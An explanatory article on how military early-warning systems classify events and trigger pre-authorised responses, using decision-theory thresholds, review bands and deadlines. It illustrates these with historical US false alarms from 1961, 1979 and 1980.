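# Pre-authorised response thresholds in military warning and command systems

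## Detection, classification and responses approved in advance

Early-warning systems are networks of sensors, computers and command posts that armed forces use to detect and report possible attacks. They are part of command and control, which comprises the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders receive information and direct their forces. Because much of what the sensors detect is harmless, the system classifies each event with a label such as "aircraft" or "anti-radiation missile" (a missile that homes in on radar emissions). The label largely determines whether people examine the event before anyone responds, or whether a response begins that a commander approved in advance for events of that class.

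A threshold is a preset condition that an event must meet to receive a given label or trigger a given response. The response may range from a telephone call to a nuclear launch.

### One plume, two routes

A 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, sets out what to do when, for example, an infrared satellite registers a plume of hot gas over the ocean. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) explains that the instruction divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. A newer instruction may have replaced it, though Hayes considers the basic design still current.

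Detection means distinguishing a real event from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out from the event's location and direction whether it threatens anyone the system protects. A missile event counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the area within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, national security interests or allies. Planned American and Canadian launches have their own category, so whether a launch was scheduled can affect how its plume is classified. Notification means sending the result to the command centres. Operators who report the wrong missile type must correct their report, because the type "prompts certain actions" at higher levels of command.

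Computers do much of the detection and classification. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe software that classifies the first alerts and escalates them when the data cross a preset limit, for example by showing a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory.

If the plume's projected path ends in North America, the event goes to human review, in which people judge the particular event before the response to it begins. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) describes how this review worked in the 1980s. Duty officers at the command posts confer, and operators call the ground station to ask whether its screens show the same launch. If they do, more senior officers join, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, then reports high or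 low confidence in the warning to the president, who alone decides whether to launch. High confidence requires dual phenomenology, which is confirmation by two sensors that rely on different physical signals, such as infrared and radar. If the plume was only a solar reflection, the reviewers should discover this, and the episode then ends as a false alarm, a report of an attack when there is none.

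Accounts differ on when detection by a second sensor is required. According to Saltini and colleagues, an American alert goes out only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Marsh's account, the first conference convenes before the second detection, and the 2011 instruction also lets a single sensor's operator notify the command centres. The two-sensor rule probably applies to a confident report to the president, while lower-level staff start work after one sensor detects the threat.

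If the plume instead rises a few hundred kilometres from an American base abroad, and the missile under it has a short range, the instruction treats this as theatre warning, with different priorities. Because such missiles arrive so soon, commanders in the field adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which means the fastest possible report, even if more reports are false. An air-defence battery near the base may also have orders to fire on anything its computer labels an incoming ballistic missile. Firing is then a pre-authorised response, an action approved beforehand for a class of events, which needs no new decision by the authority that approved it. The approval is in the battery's rules of engagement, its standing orders on when it may fire. To protect friendly aircraft, the crew also has IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that those aircraft answer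 automatically.

### What "automatic" can mean

Writers on nuclear warning often call a system automatic without specifying which part is automatic. In automatic classification, a computer labels the event and people decide everything after that. In automatic action, crossing the threshold starts the response without a human decision. In pre-delegation, a commander authorises a subordinate in advance to use weapons under stated conditions, so a person still acts but does not have to call headquarters first.

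Detection, classification and responses approved in advance can each exist without the others. Marsh cites the strategist Paul Bracken, who wrote of "automatic retaliation" by officers with emergency authority to use nuclear weapons on indications of an attack. Bracken noted that this strategy requires no computers or radar, though it runs more smoothly with them. Conversely, software could classify every track in a system where no missile could be launched without the president's order. Marsh complained that earlier researchers had conflated the two. One of them, Bereanu, modelled the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as a single chain in which one false alarm triggered every later step. Marsh objected that this left out the people in the chain. The objection is fair for the system Marsh described, but it would be weaker for one in which those people followed a rule instead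 of judging the event themselves.

Human control over weapons that can pick their own targets is usually described in terms of a "loop". A human is in the loop if the system does not act until a person approves, and on the loop if the system acts unless a person stops it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, maps these terms onto the official American ones. In-the-loop control roughly matches the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. On-the-loop control comes closest to the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets itself but lets an operator intervene and end the engagement. The official definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that the White House ordered the Pentagon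 to review in 2026.

The operator's role depends as much on orders as on engineering. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target. That puts the operator in the loop by choice, although the drone does not need it. American policy does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists that supposed requirement among the myths about the US directive, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

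Either phrase can also apply whether or not the person is thinking about the event. A crew member who presses the button because standing orders require firing on that class of track is in the loop but is still carrying out a pre-authorised response.

### The scale of responses

How much a wrong label matters depends on what it sets off.

| Response | What happens | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Waking senior officers | They join a conference and assess the warning | Yes, at the cost of some time and attention |
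| Readying forces on the ground | Bomber crews start their engines and wait | Yes, by a further order |
| Launching aircraft for their own safety | Bombers fly to holding positions | Yes, while a recall order can reach them |
| Firing an interceptor | An air-defence battery engages an incoming object | No, once the interceptor strikes |
| Nuclear retaliation | Missiles leave their silos or submarines | No |

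*No Launch on Warning*, Phillips's paper for the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, describes a case from the lower half of the scale. On the night of 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, lost every line to NORAD and to the radar warning sites. Its commander could not tell whether the cause was a breakdown or an attack. B-52 crews started their engines, with instructions not to take off. The alert ended when the crew of a bomber already flying near the warning radar in Greenland contacted the station and reported that no attack had taken place. The supposedly independent lines had all run through one relay station in Colorado, where a small fire had interrupted them.

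Phillips also reports the recollection of a former maintenance technician at a bomber base in Plattsburgh, New York. In this version, the crews there first received a coded order to take off and bomb their targets, and the correction arrived before any aircraft had left the ground. This is one person's memory, told long afterwards, but it illustrates that a response is "reversible" only if there is a working line of communication to the people who have to stop.

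Taking off is a bigger step. In 1979, the president's airborne command post took off without the president after a war-games tape ran on a live warning computer. Marsh explains that bombers that scramble on warning fly to holding positions and wait for an order to attack or return. Silo-based missiles cannot be held this way once launched. An interceptor falls between the two. It is a defensive weapon that saves lives if the target is classified correctly, but in 2003 American Patriot batteries fired on allied aircraft and killed their crews.

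RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, proposes asking before acting on a warning whether others can see the response, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to unwind, and whether it narrows later options. A bomber take-off can be reversed, but it is easy to see, and the other side may take it for preparation to attack and respond before the recall order goes out.

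Writers disagree about the terms for the highest level of response. Marsh used "launch on warning" for launching nuclear missiles before any warhead lands, on the evidence of one kind of sensor, and "launch under attack" for doing so only after two kinds of sensor agree. This distinction is useful because it separates launches by how much evidence supports them. But Phillips points out that the Joint Chiefs' dictionary of the late 1970s defined launch under attack simply as a launch after warning and before first impact, and other people use the phrase for a launch after the first detonation. Phillips thought the two-sensor version too unreliable because, if one system lost contact, there would be great pressure to act on the other alone. The distinction may not apply to some states. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026)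 judge that China's posture probably lacks dual phenomenology, the requirement that two kinds of sensor agree, though they think automated retaliation is unlikely there. RAND describes Russia's "Dead Hand" as an automated system that allows a nuclear launch without real-time commands from national leaders.

### Why commanders decide beforehand

The plainest reason to approve responses in advance is that the decision window can be shorter than the consultation a new decision needs. The window runs from an event's detection to the last moment at which a response would still work. In Marsh's scenarios, an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour and a submarine-launched one for about twelve minutes. Detection, the conferences, the president's decision and the launch procedure must all fit within the flight time.

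The United States built the ability to launch nuclear weapons while under attack because it feared losing the means to respond at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) explains that an attack could destroy most of its nuclear forces, the command system and even the president. Carnegie also warns that under time pressure a president might fail to answer a real attack or might answer a false one, and it recommends letting the president order a delayed response. Prompt launch has long had critics, including some inside the government such as the White House adviser William Odom, whose critique is among the records posted by the National Security Archive (2019). Successive administrations have nevertheless kept the option. The American response is pre-planned rather than pre-authorised, because planners prepare the strike in advance but the president still decides whether to order it.

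The other reason to approve responses in advance is that communications may be cut. Marsh argued that a few command centres could not safely control a whole arsenal, because an enemy could find and destroy them first. Many officers in many places are therefore physically able to fire, though they need authorisation and must follow elaborate procedures. A high-altitude nuclear explosion would make communication harder still, because its electromagnetic pulse disrupts unshielded electronics over a wide area. A subordinate who is cut off cannot respond without prior authority. Granting that authority allows a response even if headquarters is lost, but the subordinate could still make a mistake, and no superior would be left to correct it.

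Marsh described this as a conflict between negative control, which prevents accidental or unauthorised use, and positive control, which makes sure forces carry out a genuine order. Strengthening one weakens the other, and how much depends on the command arrangements.

The same trade-off applies to the least consequential responses. Hayes found that in peacetime the 2011 instruction requires operators of the theatre warning system to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before sending a missile report. In a crisis or in wartime, the site commander may reduce this to one. The response is only a message, and a second message can cancel it, although someone may already have acted on the first.

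### Judgement moves to the rule

Commanders who approve a response in advance exercise judgement about a class of events, perhaps years before any of those events occurs. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue more generally in *Losing the Loop* that as systems become more autonomous, human judgement shifts into system design and policy, and deliberation at the point of action disappears.

Whoever wrote the orders for the battery near the base had test results, legal advice and time to argue, all of which the crew lacks. But they had to guess what would be in the sky, and they could not know that a friendly aircraft would come home on an unexpected course with a broken IFF set. They also had to choose how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer attacks. Theatre commanders made that choice for missile warning when they adopted "assured" reporting, and every operator on shift has worked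 within it since.

Annett and Giordano propose restoring some judgement through mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, with more human involvement where the risk is high. This suits a decision that can take half an hour, but a battery with a missile closing on it may not have time for a checkpoint. In that case, the main chance to catch a bad decision is before the weapon enters service.

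The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons that use lethal force before formal development and again before fielding. It waives that review for several groups of weapons, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems must still pass testing and legal review, their operators must be trained, and the systems may select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). There is a case for the exemption, since the defenders of a base under missile attack need a fast response. But the operators of these weapons also have the least time to judge an event for themselves, so the exemption removes a layer of scrutiny from the systems that depend most on rules set in advance.

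## How a threshold sends an event to review or to a response

Whoever writes a standing order to fire must decide in advance how sure the crew must be of an attack before firing. Decision theory has a formula for this with only two inputs, the harm from a wrongful response and the harm from a missed attack. It is harder to estimate how likely an attack is once an alarm has sounded, and to know whether anyone will have time to check the alarm.

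### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that an event is an attack. A crew who respond are wrong only if the event is harmless, so the expected cost of responding is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a wrongful response. A crew who hold back are wrong only if the event is an attack, so the expected cost of holding back is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed attack. Responding is the cheaper choice whenever

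p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two mistakes cause equal losses, the threshold is 50%. If a miss causes four times the loss of a wrongful response, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for machine classifiers, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected loss, even if another label is more probable. With a threshold of 20%, a crew should fire on an event that has a 25% chance of being a threat, even though it is probably harmless.

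C_miss covers only the harm that the response would have prevented. If interceptors hit only half the time, C_miss halves, and the threshold in this example rises from 20% to 33%. Nuclear retaliation fits the formula less well, because a launch does not stop the warheads already on their way. The harm from waiting is the possible loss of the missiles and commanders needed to answer the attack, and people disagree widely about how much that matters.

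Each response needs its own threshold. Even a small chance of attack may justify starting a bomber's engines, but firing an interceptor that might kill a friendly crew requires more certainty.

Nuclear strategists applied the same rule to the most extreme response, an all-out first strike. In the economist Schelling's (1980) version, a player holds back as long as the odds of being attacked, p/(1 − p), stay below the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the break-even probability of attack the "critical risk". He calculated it from the values a government places on peace, striking first and being struck first. If these are 100, 20 and 0, the critical risk is (100 − 20)/(100 − 0), or 80%. If the value of being struck first falls to −100, the critical risk drops to 40%.

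Ellsberg's own example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one. But they would make an American first strike more damaging, so Soviet leaders would need less certainty that one was coming before they preferred to strike first. He warned that if the critical risk were low enough, a Soviet strike could look rational even on the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces. He preferred missiles that could survive an attack, such as those on submarines, because they raise the other side's threshold.

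### How much an alarm should count

Bayes' rule gives p from how common attacks are among all detected events and how often the sensor flags attacks and harmless events. If 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, and a sensor flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, then out of 100,000 events it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Of the 1,098 flagged events, 99 are attacks, so p for a flagged event is about 9%.

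The odds of an attack start at 1 to 999. One alarm multiplies them by 99, which raises the probability of an attack to about 9%. A second alarm from an independent sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds by 99 again and raises the probability to about 91%. With the 20% threshold, the crew should hold fire after one alarm and fire after two.

This jump depends on the sensors failing independently. If a common fault makes the second sensor repeat one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, instead of one in a hundred, the probability after two alarms is only about 50%. If the second sensor repeats four in ten, the probability falls just below the threshold. The relay-station fire of 1961 was such a fault, so the loss of every line at once was only slightly stronger evidence than the loss of one.

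Adjusting the sensor does not remove the problem. Schelling described a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, a criterion that reduces one error increases the other. If operators retuned the sensor in the example to catch 99.9% of attacks, and it then flagged 5% of harmless events, only 2% of its alarms would be attacks. Theatre commanders accepted a similar trade-off with "assured" warning.

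The starting estimate of how many events are attacks is the weakest number in the calculation. If a crisis persuades commanders that 1 event in 100 is an attack, the probability that a single alarm is real rises from 9% to 50%, and the crew should fire on evidence they would have disregarded the week before. The probability crosses the 20% threshold when the starting estimate reaches roughly 1 in 400. For nuclear attack, nobody has a record from which to count such a rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that these probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy", and asks how decision-makers should treat that uncertainty when a mistake could mean accidental nuclear war. A threshold of exactly 20% has limited value if the probability of attack could be anywhere from 9% to 50%.

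A sensor's silence is also evidence, and in the example it divides the odds of an attack by 99. But silence is not always reassuring. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) applied Bayesian updating to the weeks before Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which people misread at the time. They also concluded that the possible attacks were each fairly unlikely, but that the consequences were serious enough that such an analysis would have been useful to decision-makers.

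Air defence combines a very low threshold with a very low starting probability. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, estimated that failing to fire a Patriot could cost thousands of lives, while firing wrongly could kill fewer than ten people in a friendly aircraft. Weighing 1,000 deaths against 10 gives a threshold of about 1%, so an alarm that indicates a 9% chance of an enemy missile would be ample reason to fire. But if friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, as they did over Iraq in 2003, the starting probability may be nearer 1 in 10,000. The same alarm then indicates only about a 1% chance, and the formula barely favours either choice.

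### Review as a third option

A crew may be able to have someone review an event instead of ignoring it or firing. Researchers in pattern recognition study this as classification with a reject option, where "reject" means declining to label a doubtful case. The lecture *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* notes that the classifier can then pass the case to another system or to a human supervisor.

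Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting cases and how the error rate changes with the number rejected. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two classes and equally costly errors. The rule uses one number, c, the cost of rejecting a case as a fraction of the cost of an error. If p is the estimated probability that a case is positive, the classifier labels it positive when p is above 1 − c, labels it negative when p is below c, and rejects it otherwise. If c is 0.2, it labels cases where p is above 80% or below 20%. The probability need not be exact, since 88% and 96% lead to the same label.

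For a battery the two errors are not equally costly, so the limits are not symmetrical. Let C_review be the cost of a review, including the crew's attention and perhaps the chance of a second shot if the first one misses. If reviewers always reach the right answer in time, the cheapest policy is:

- respond at once if p is above 1 − C_review/C_false;
- dismiss the event if p is below C_review/C_miss;
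- otherwise, review it.

If we assign a loss of 1 to a wrongful response, 4 to a miss and 0.25 to a review, the upper limit is 75% and the lower limit is about 6%. One alarm gives a probability of 9%, which is between the limits, so the event goes to review. Two alarms give 91%, which is above the upper limit, so the crew fire immediately. The limits move closer together as the loss from a review rises, and they meet at 20% when it reaches 0.8. Nothing then goes to review, and the crew are back to the simple threshold.

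A lack of time has the same effect. A review that ends too late to fire usefully cannot prevent a missed attack, so the review band exists only while the decision window is longer than the review. When the window is too short, the band splits at 20%, so events from 6% to 20% get no response and those from 20% to 75% draw fire.

### When six seconds change the route

If an object will reach a base in 60 seconds, and an interceptor must launch at least 25 seconds before impact to stop it, the decision window is 35 seconds. A review takes 30 seconds, so the crew can finish it with five seconds to spare.

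If the sensors detect the same object six seconds later, impact is 54 seconds away and the window is 29 seconds. The review no longer fits in that window, so the crew have to follow the standing rule. A hill or an awkward radar angle may have caused the delay, which may have nothing to do with whether the object is hostile.

| Evidence | Probability of attack | Window of 35 seconds | Window of 29 seconds |
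|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm; attacks are 1 event in 1,000 | 9% | Review | Hold fire |
| One alarm; attacks are 1 event in 100 | 50% | Review | Fire |
| Two independent alarms; attacks are 1 event in 1,000 | 91% | Fire | Fire |

Review times vary in practice. If they follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, the crew have an 84% chance of finishing within 35 seconds. The six-second delay leaves them 29 seconds, which halves that chance to 42%.

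*On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) analyses decisions in which someone can abandon a check partway through. An abandoned check yields no information, but the part already done still counts as a loss. The same reasoning applies to a review that may not be finished. For the event with a 50% probability of attack, firing at once has an expected loss of 0.5. A completed review removes that loss, but the review itself adds a loss of 0.25 whether or not it is finished, so it is worth starting only if the chance of finishing is above 50%. For the 9% event, the chance must be above about 69%. In both cases an 84% chance is enough and a 42% chance is not, so the table holds even when review times vary.

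That result assumes that the crew may still apply the standing rule when time runs out. If a human must approve every shot, an unfinished review means no shot. For the 50% event, the expected loss from starting a review with an 84% chance of finishing then rises from about 0.33 to 0.57, which is worse than firing immediately. A commander who requires human approval is therefore, in practice, also ordering the crew to hold fire whenever a review runs out of time. That may still be the right requirement, since the losses in this example are invented and a real commander might weigh killing a friendly crew much more heavily.

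Blum and Paté-Cornell's model treats late warnings similarly. In each period, an analyst either issues one of several alerts or waits for more signals. Each alert corresponds to a response that planners have already prepared and that needs a minimum lead time. A correct alert that gives too little notice counts as a full failure. Even correct alerts have downsides, such as lost training.

Bertuccelli's timings for Patriot suggest that six seconds is a modest variation, since the crew could take anywhere from 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch. He allowed 20 seconds before that for detecting the launch, and 20 afterward for selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile. He also doubted that the standard theory of misses and false alarms fully described the crews, who seemed to keep the same threshold and go on trusting the system even though it showed false targets. He suggested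 that a fuller model would have to include time and pressure.

### Waiting for more evidence

Sensors keep reporting while a crew decides, so the crew can also wait for another reading. Ordnance testers faced a similar choice in the Second World War. A fixed trial could require thousands of rounds even when an experienced officer could see the answer after a few hundred. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed a method for deciding when to stop testing.

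The Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling* explains the procedure. For each new observation, the tester calculates how many times more likely it would be under one hypothesis than under the other, takes the logarithm and adds it to a running total. Testing stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. In the sensor example, the total starts at −6.9, the logarithm of the initial odds. Each alarm adds 4.6 and each silent sensor subtracts 4.6. One alarm brings the total to −2.3, the 9% case, and a second to +2.3, or 91%. If the second sensor stays silent, the total returns to −6.9.

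Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. But a battery also has to deal with an individual event that is still unclear when time is nearly up.

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added a deadline. They were studying decision-making by humans and animals, but the mathematics applies to any choice between two hypotheses. Their model assigns a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a small penalty c for each unit of delay, and a penalty d for missing the deadline, whose timing the decision-maker may not know. At each moment, it is best to keep observing while the probability that a given hypothesis is true lies within a certain range. They proved that, for a large class of deadlines, this range never widens and eventually disappears. Waiting one more step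 always adds an expected penalty of at least c, and this penalty grows as the deadline approaches because time may run out before the next observation.

Frazier and Yu treated both errors as equally bad, so their limits converge on 50%. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful response, the limits should converge on 20%, because that is the threshold for anyone who must decide immediately. An order that sets one fixed level of certainty for a whole engagement is probably too lax at the start or too strict at the end. A better order would require strong evidence while time remains and accept weaker evidence later.

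Frazier and Yu had to assume that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. Otherwise, the range might widen because people would prefer to let time run out. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) shows that under more general assumptions the boundary need not move steadily in one direction, or even be continuous.

The best time to act also depends on what is lost by waiting. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a test that receives the same reward for rejecting a hypothesis at any time up to a fixed deadline. For one standard problem, testing the mean of normally distributed data, the best test uses every observation and decides only at the deadline. A battery crew that thought nothing was lost by waiting would likewise fire at the last possible moment. In air defence, something usually is lost, because an early shot may leave time for another.

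### A review band with almost nothing in it

The three-way rule protects people only if some events fall in the middle. Walusimbi and Ssentongo (2026) give a non-military example in *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS*. Their prototype monitors a university's records and payment system for attacks such as password guessing and payment fraud. It gives each session a risk score from 0 to 1 and sorts it into one of four tiers. They tested it on simulated sessions.

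| Tier | Risk score | Automatic response | Test sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.35 | Log the session | 20,323 |
| Medium | 0.35 to 0.65 | Ask for further proof of identity and slow the session | 8 |
| High | 0.65 to 0.85 | Lock the account temporarily and pause transactions | 5 |
| Critical | 0.85 and above | Suspend the account and freeze its finances | 1,853 |

The two middle tiers cover half of the scale but received only 13 of 22,189 sessions, or about 0.06%. Walusimbi and Ssentongo call the distribution of scores "strongly bimodal", meaning that almost all scores lie near one end of the scale or the other.

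All four responses start automatically, and administrators learn of the upper three through a dashboard, a push notification or an urgent text or email. The 13 sessions did not go to human review. If the university had added human review at Medium and High, reviewers would have seen those 13 cases, while the software would still have suspended 1,853 accounts without review. An administrator can restore a suspended account, but a battery that sorted aircraft by the same kind of score could not undo a hit.

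An almost empty review band is not a problem if the software's confident scores are accurate, and in this simulation they mostly were. The software caught 99.8% of attacks, and 99.4% of the sessions it flagged were attacks. Those rates still imply about eleven false alarms. Most of these probably scored Critical, so a review of the middle tiers would have missed them. Real sessions may also be harder to separate than simulated ones. Before relying on a review band, a commander would need to know how many events fall inside it and how many of the mistakes fall outside it.

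*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another security prototype, in which a medium-risk alert does need an administrator's approval before the system blocks anything. A high-risk alert can trigger an immediate block under set conditions, while a low-risk one goes on a watchlist. Blocks have time limits, and administrators can reverse them.

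Before the administrator decides, a small language model prepares an analysis, which took about 31 seconds on average for medium-risk alerts. The model added little for familiar types of alert. Fixed rules and stored reference notes alone met all the automatic quality checks in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 18 of 30 when the model took part. The system ran only one analysis at a time, and when eight medium-risk alerts arrived together, the longest wait for the model was 117.5 seconds. With a decision window of 35 seconds, the first administrator would have had about four seconds to read the analysis and decide, and the window for the next alert would have closed before its analysis was ready.

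## How missile-warning systems passed false alarms up the chain

In 1979 and 1980, American officers reviewed missile warnings in three kinds of telephone conference: missile display, threat assessment and missile attack. Much of the public record comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated a run of false alarms in June 1980. The report describes the procedure, counts the conferences and reconstructs what went wrong.

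### Who joined, and what followed

Four command posts received missile warnings: NORAD's in Colorado, Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a backup to the Pentagon centre in Maryland. Infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD.

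| Conference | Who called it | Who joined | What it set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Usually the Pentagon centre | Duty officers at the four command posts | Evaluation of the data |
| Threat assessment | The Pentagon centre, once NORAD's commander thought a threat possible | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Steps to protect forces and commanders, such as readying airborne command posts for take-off |
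| Missile attack | The Pentagon centre, if the threat persisted | All senior officials, including the president | A presidential decision on how to respond |

Under a list of emergency calls drawn up by the White House (1977), the Pentagon needed to connect only a White House communications duty officer for a threat assessment conference. For a missile attack conference, it also connected the national security adviser, and the most senior person on the line could ask for the president without further clearance. The list also required a threat assessment conference to become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning.

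As a protective measure, SAC's duty controller could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start their engines without waiting for any of the conferences, while the other command posts were still assessing the warning. Both this step and the take-off of an airborne command post were reversible.

### How often alarms went further

In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Over the 18 months, they averaged about seven conferences a day. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and no one had ever called a missile attack conference.

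Hart and Goldwater traced all the routine conferences to something a sensor had picked up or to a change in a sensor's position or settings. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so harmless sources of infrared set off many conferences.

Faulty computers and communications equipment were a separate source of error. NORAD kept no record of such faults before June 1980, but its spokesmen guessed that they occurred two or three times a year. Four are known from the 18 months, and two of them led to threat assessment conferences. Sensor events accounted for nearly all of about 3,850 display conferences but also led to only two threat assessment conferences. The sample of four faults is small and leaves out any that nobody noticed. Still, officers dealt with odd sensor readings every day and had hardly any practice with false missile warnings caused by computer faults.

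The two sensor events show how much discretion the officers used. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but kept the conference at its existing level, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

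If the 1977 list still applied, that officer was required to escalate and did not. He was right, but Odom was not entirely reassured. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have had the president on the line at once, with only uncertain data to offer.

The warning on 15 March 1980 followed a real launch, in which Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands as training. For one missile, the computers projected a "fan" of possible paths that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. on 14 March, Washington time. A threat assessment conference opened two minutes later, and the president's airborne command post began rolling in the same minute. The conference ended after five minutes, when it became clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka,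 in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought that calling the conference had been prudent.

Some alarms were doubtful from the start because of where they came from. In June 1978 a computer error at a radar in North Dakota caused a seven-minute threat assessment conference, the third of that year. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that this radar would be among the last to detect a real attack. If the sensors ahead of it had detected nothing, the alarm was probably false.

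### A simulated attack on a live display

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) reports that bomber crews also boarded their aircraft and missile crews went on the highest alert. All of these steps were reversible. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the false data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

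The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. It calls the usual story, that somebody loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a secret complaint about it. He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had informed the top American leaders at the time.

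### The alarm of 3 June 1980

NORAD sent messages to the other command posts around the clock to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route, so its officers saw nothing unusual, and they had no way to see the outgoing messages.

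The surviving documents conflict on some of what followed. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig put their accounts on a single timeline on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023).

At 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's officers telephoned NORAD and learned that it had no sign of a launch. At 2:27 SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later and SAC's display emptied. The crews then received orders to shut down their engines but stay on board.

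The false numbers soon returned. At 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched ones. The Pentagon duty officer opened a missile display conference at 2:39. Shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles appeared, all of which had supposedly already landed. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40.

By then nobody seems to have believed the displays. Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons:

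- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack.
- Each command post was seeing a different attack.

Yet at 2:49 the Pentagon duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Two minutes later, US Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. NORAD issued a formal "no" at 2:54. The conference ended at 2:57, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

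Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, but a NORAD talking paper, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, puts the take-off three minutes before that formal confirmation. Both accounts put the take-off well after NORAD had first judged the data false.

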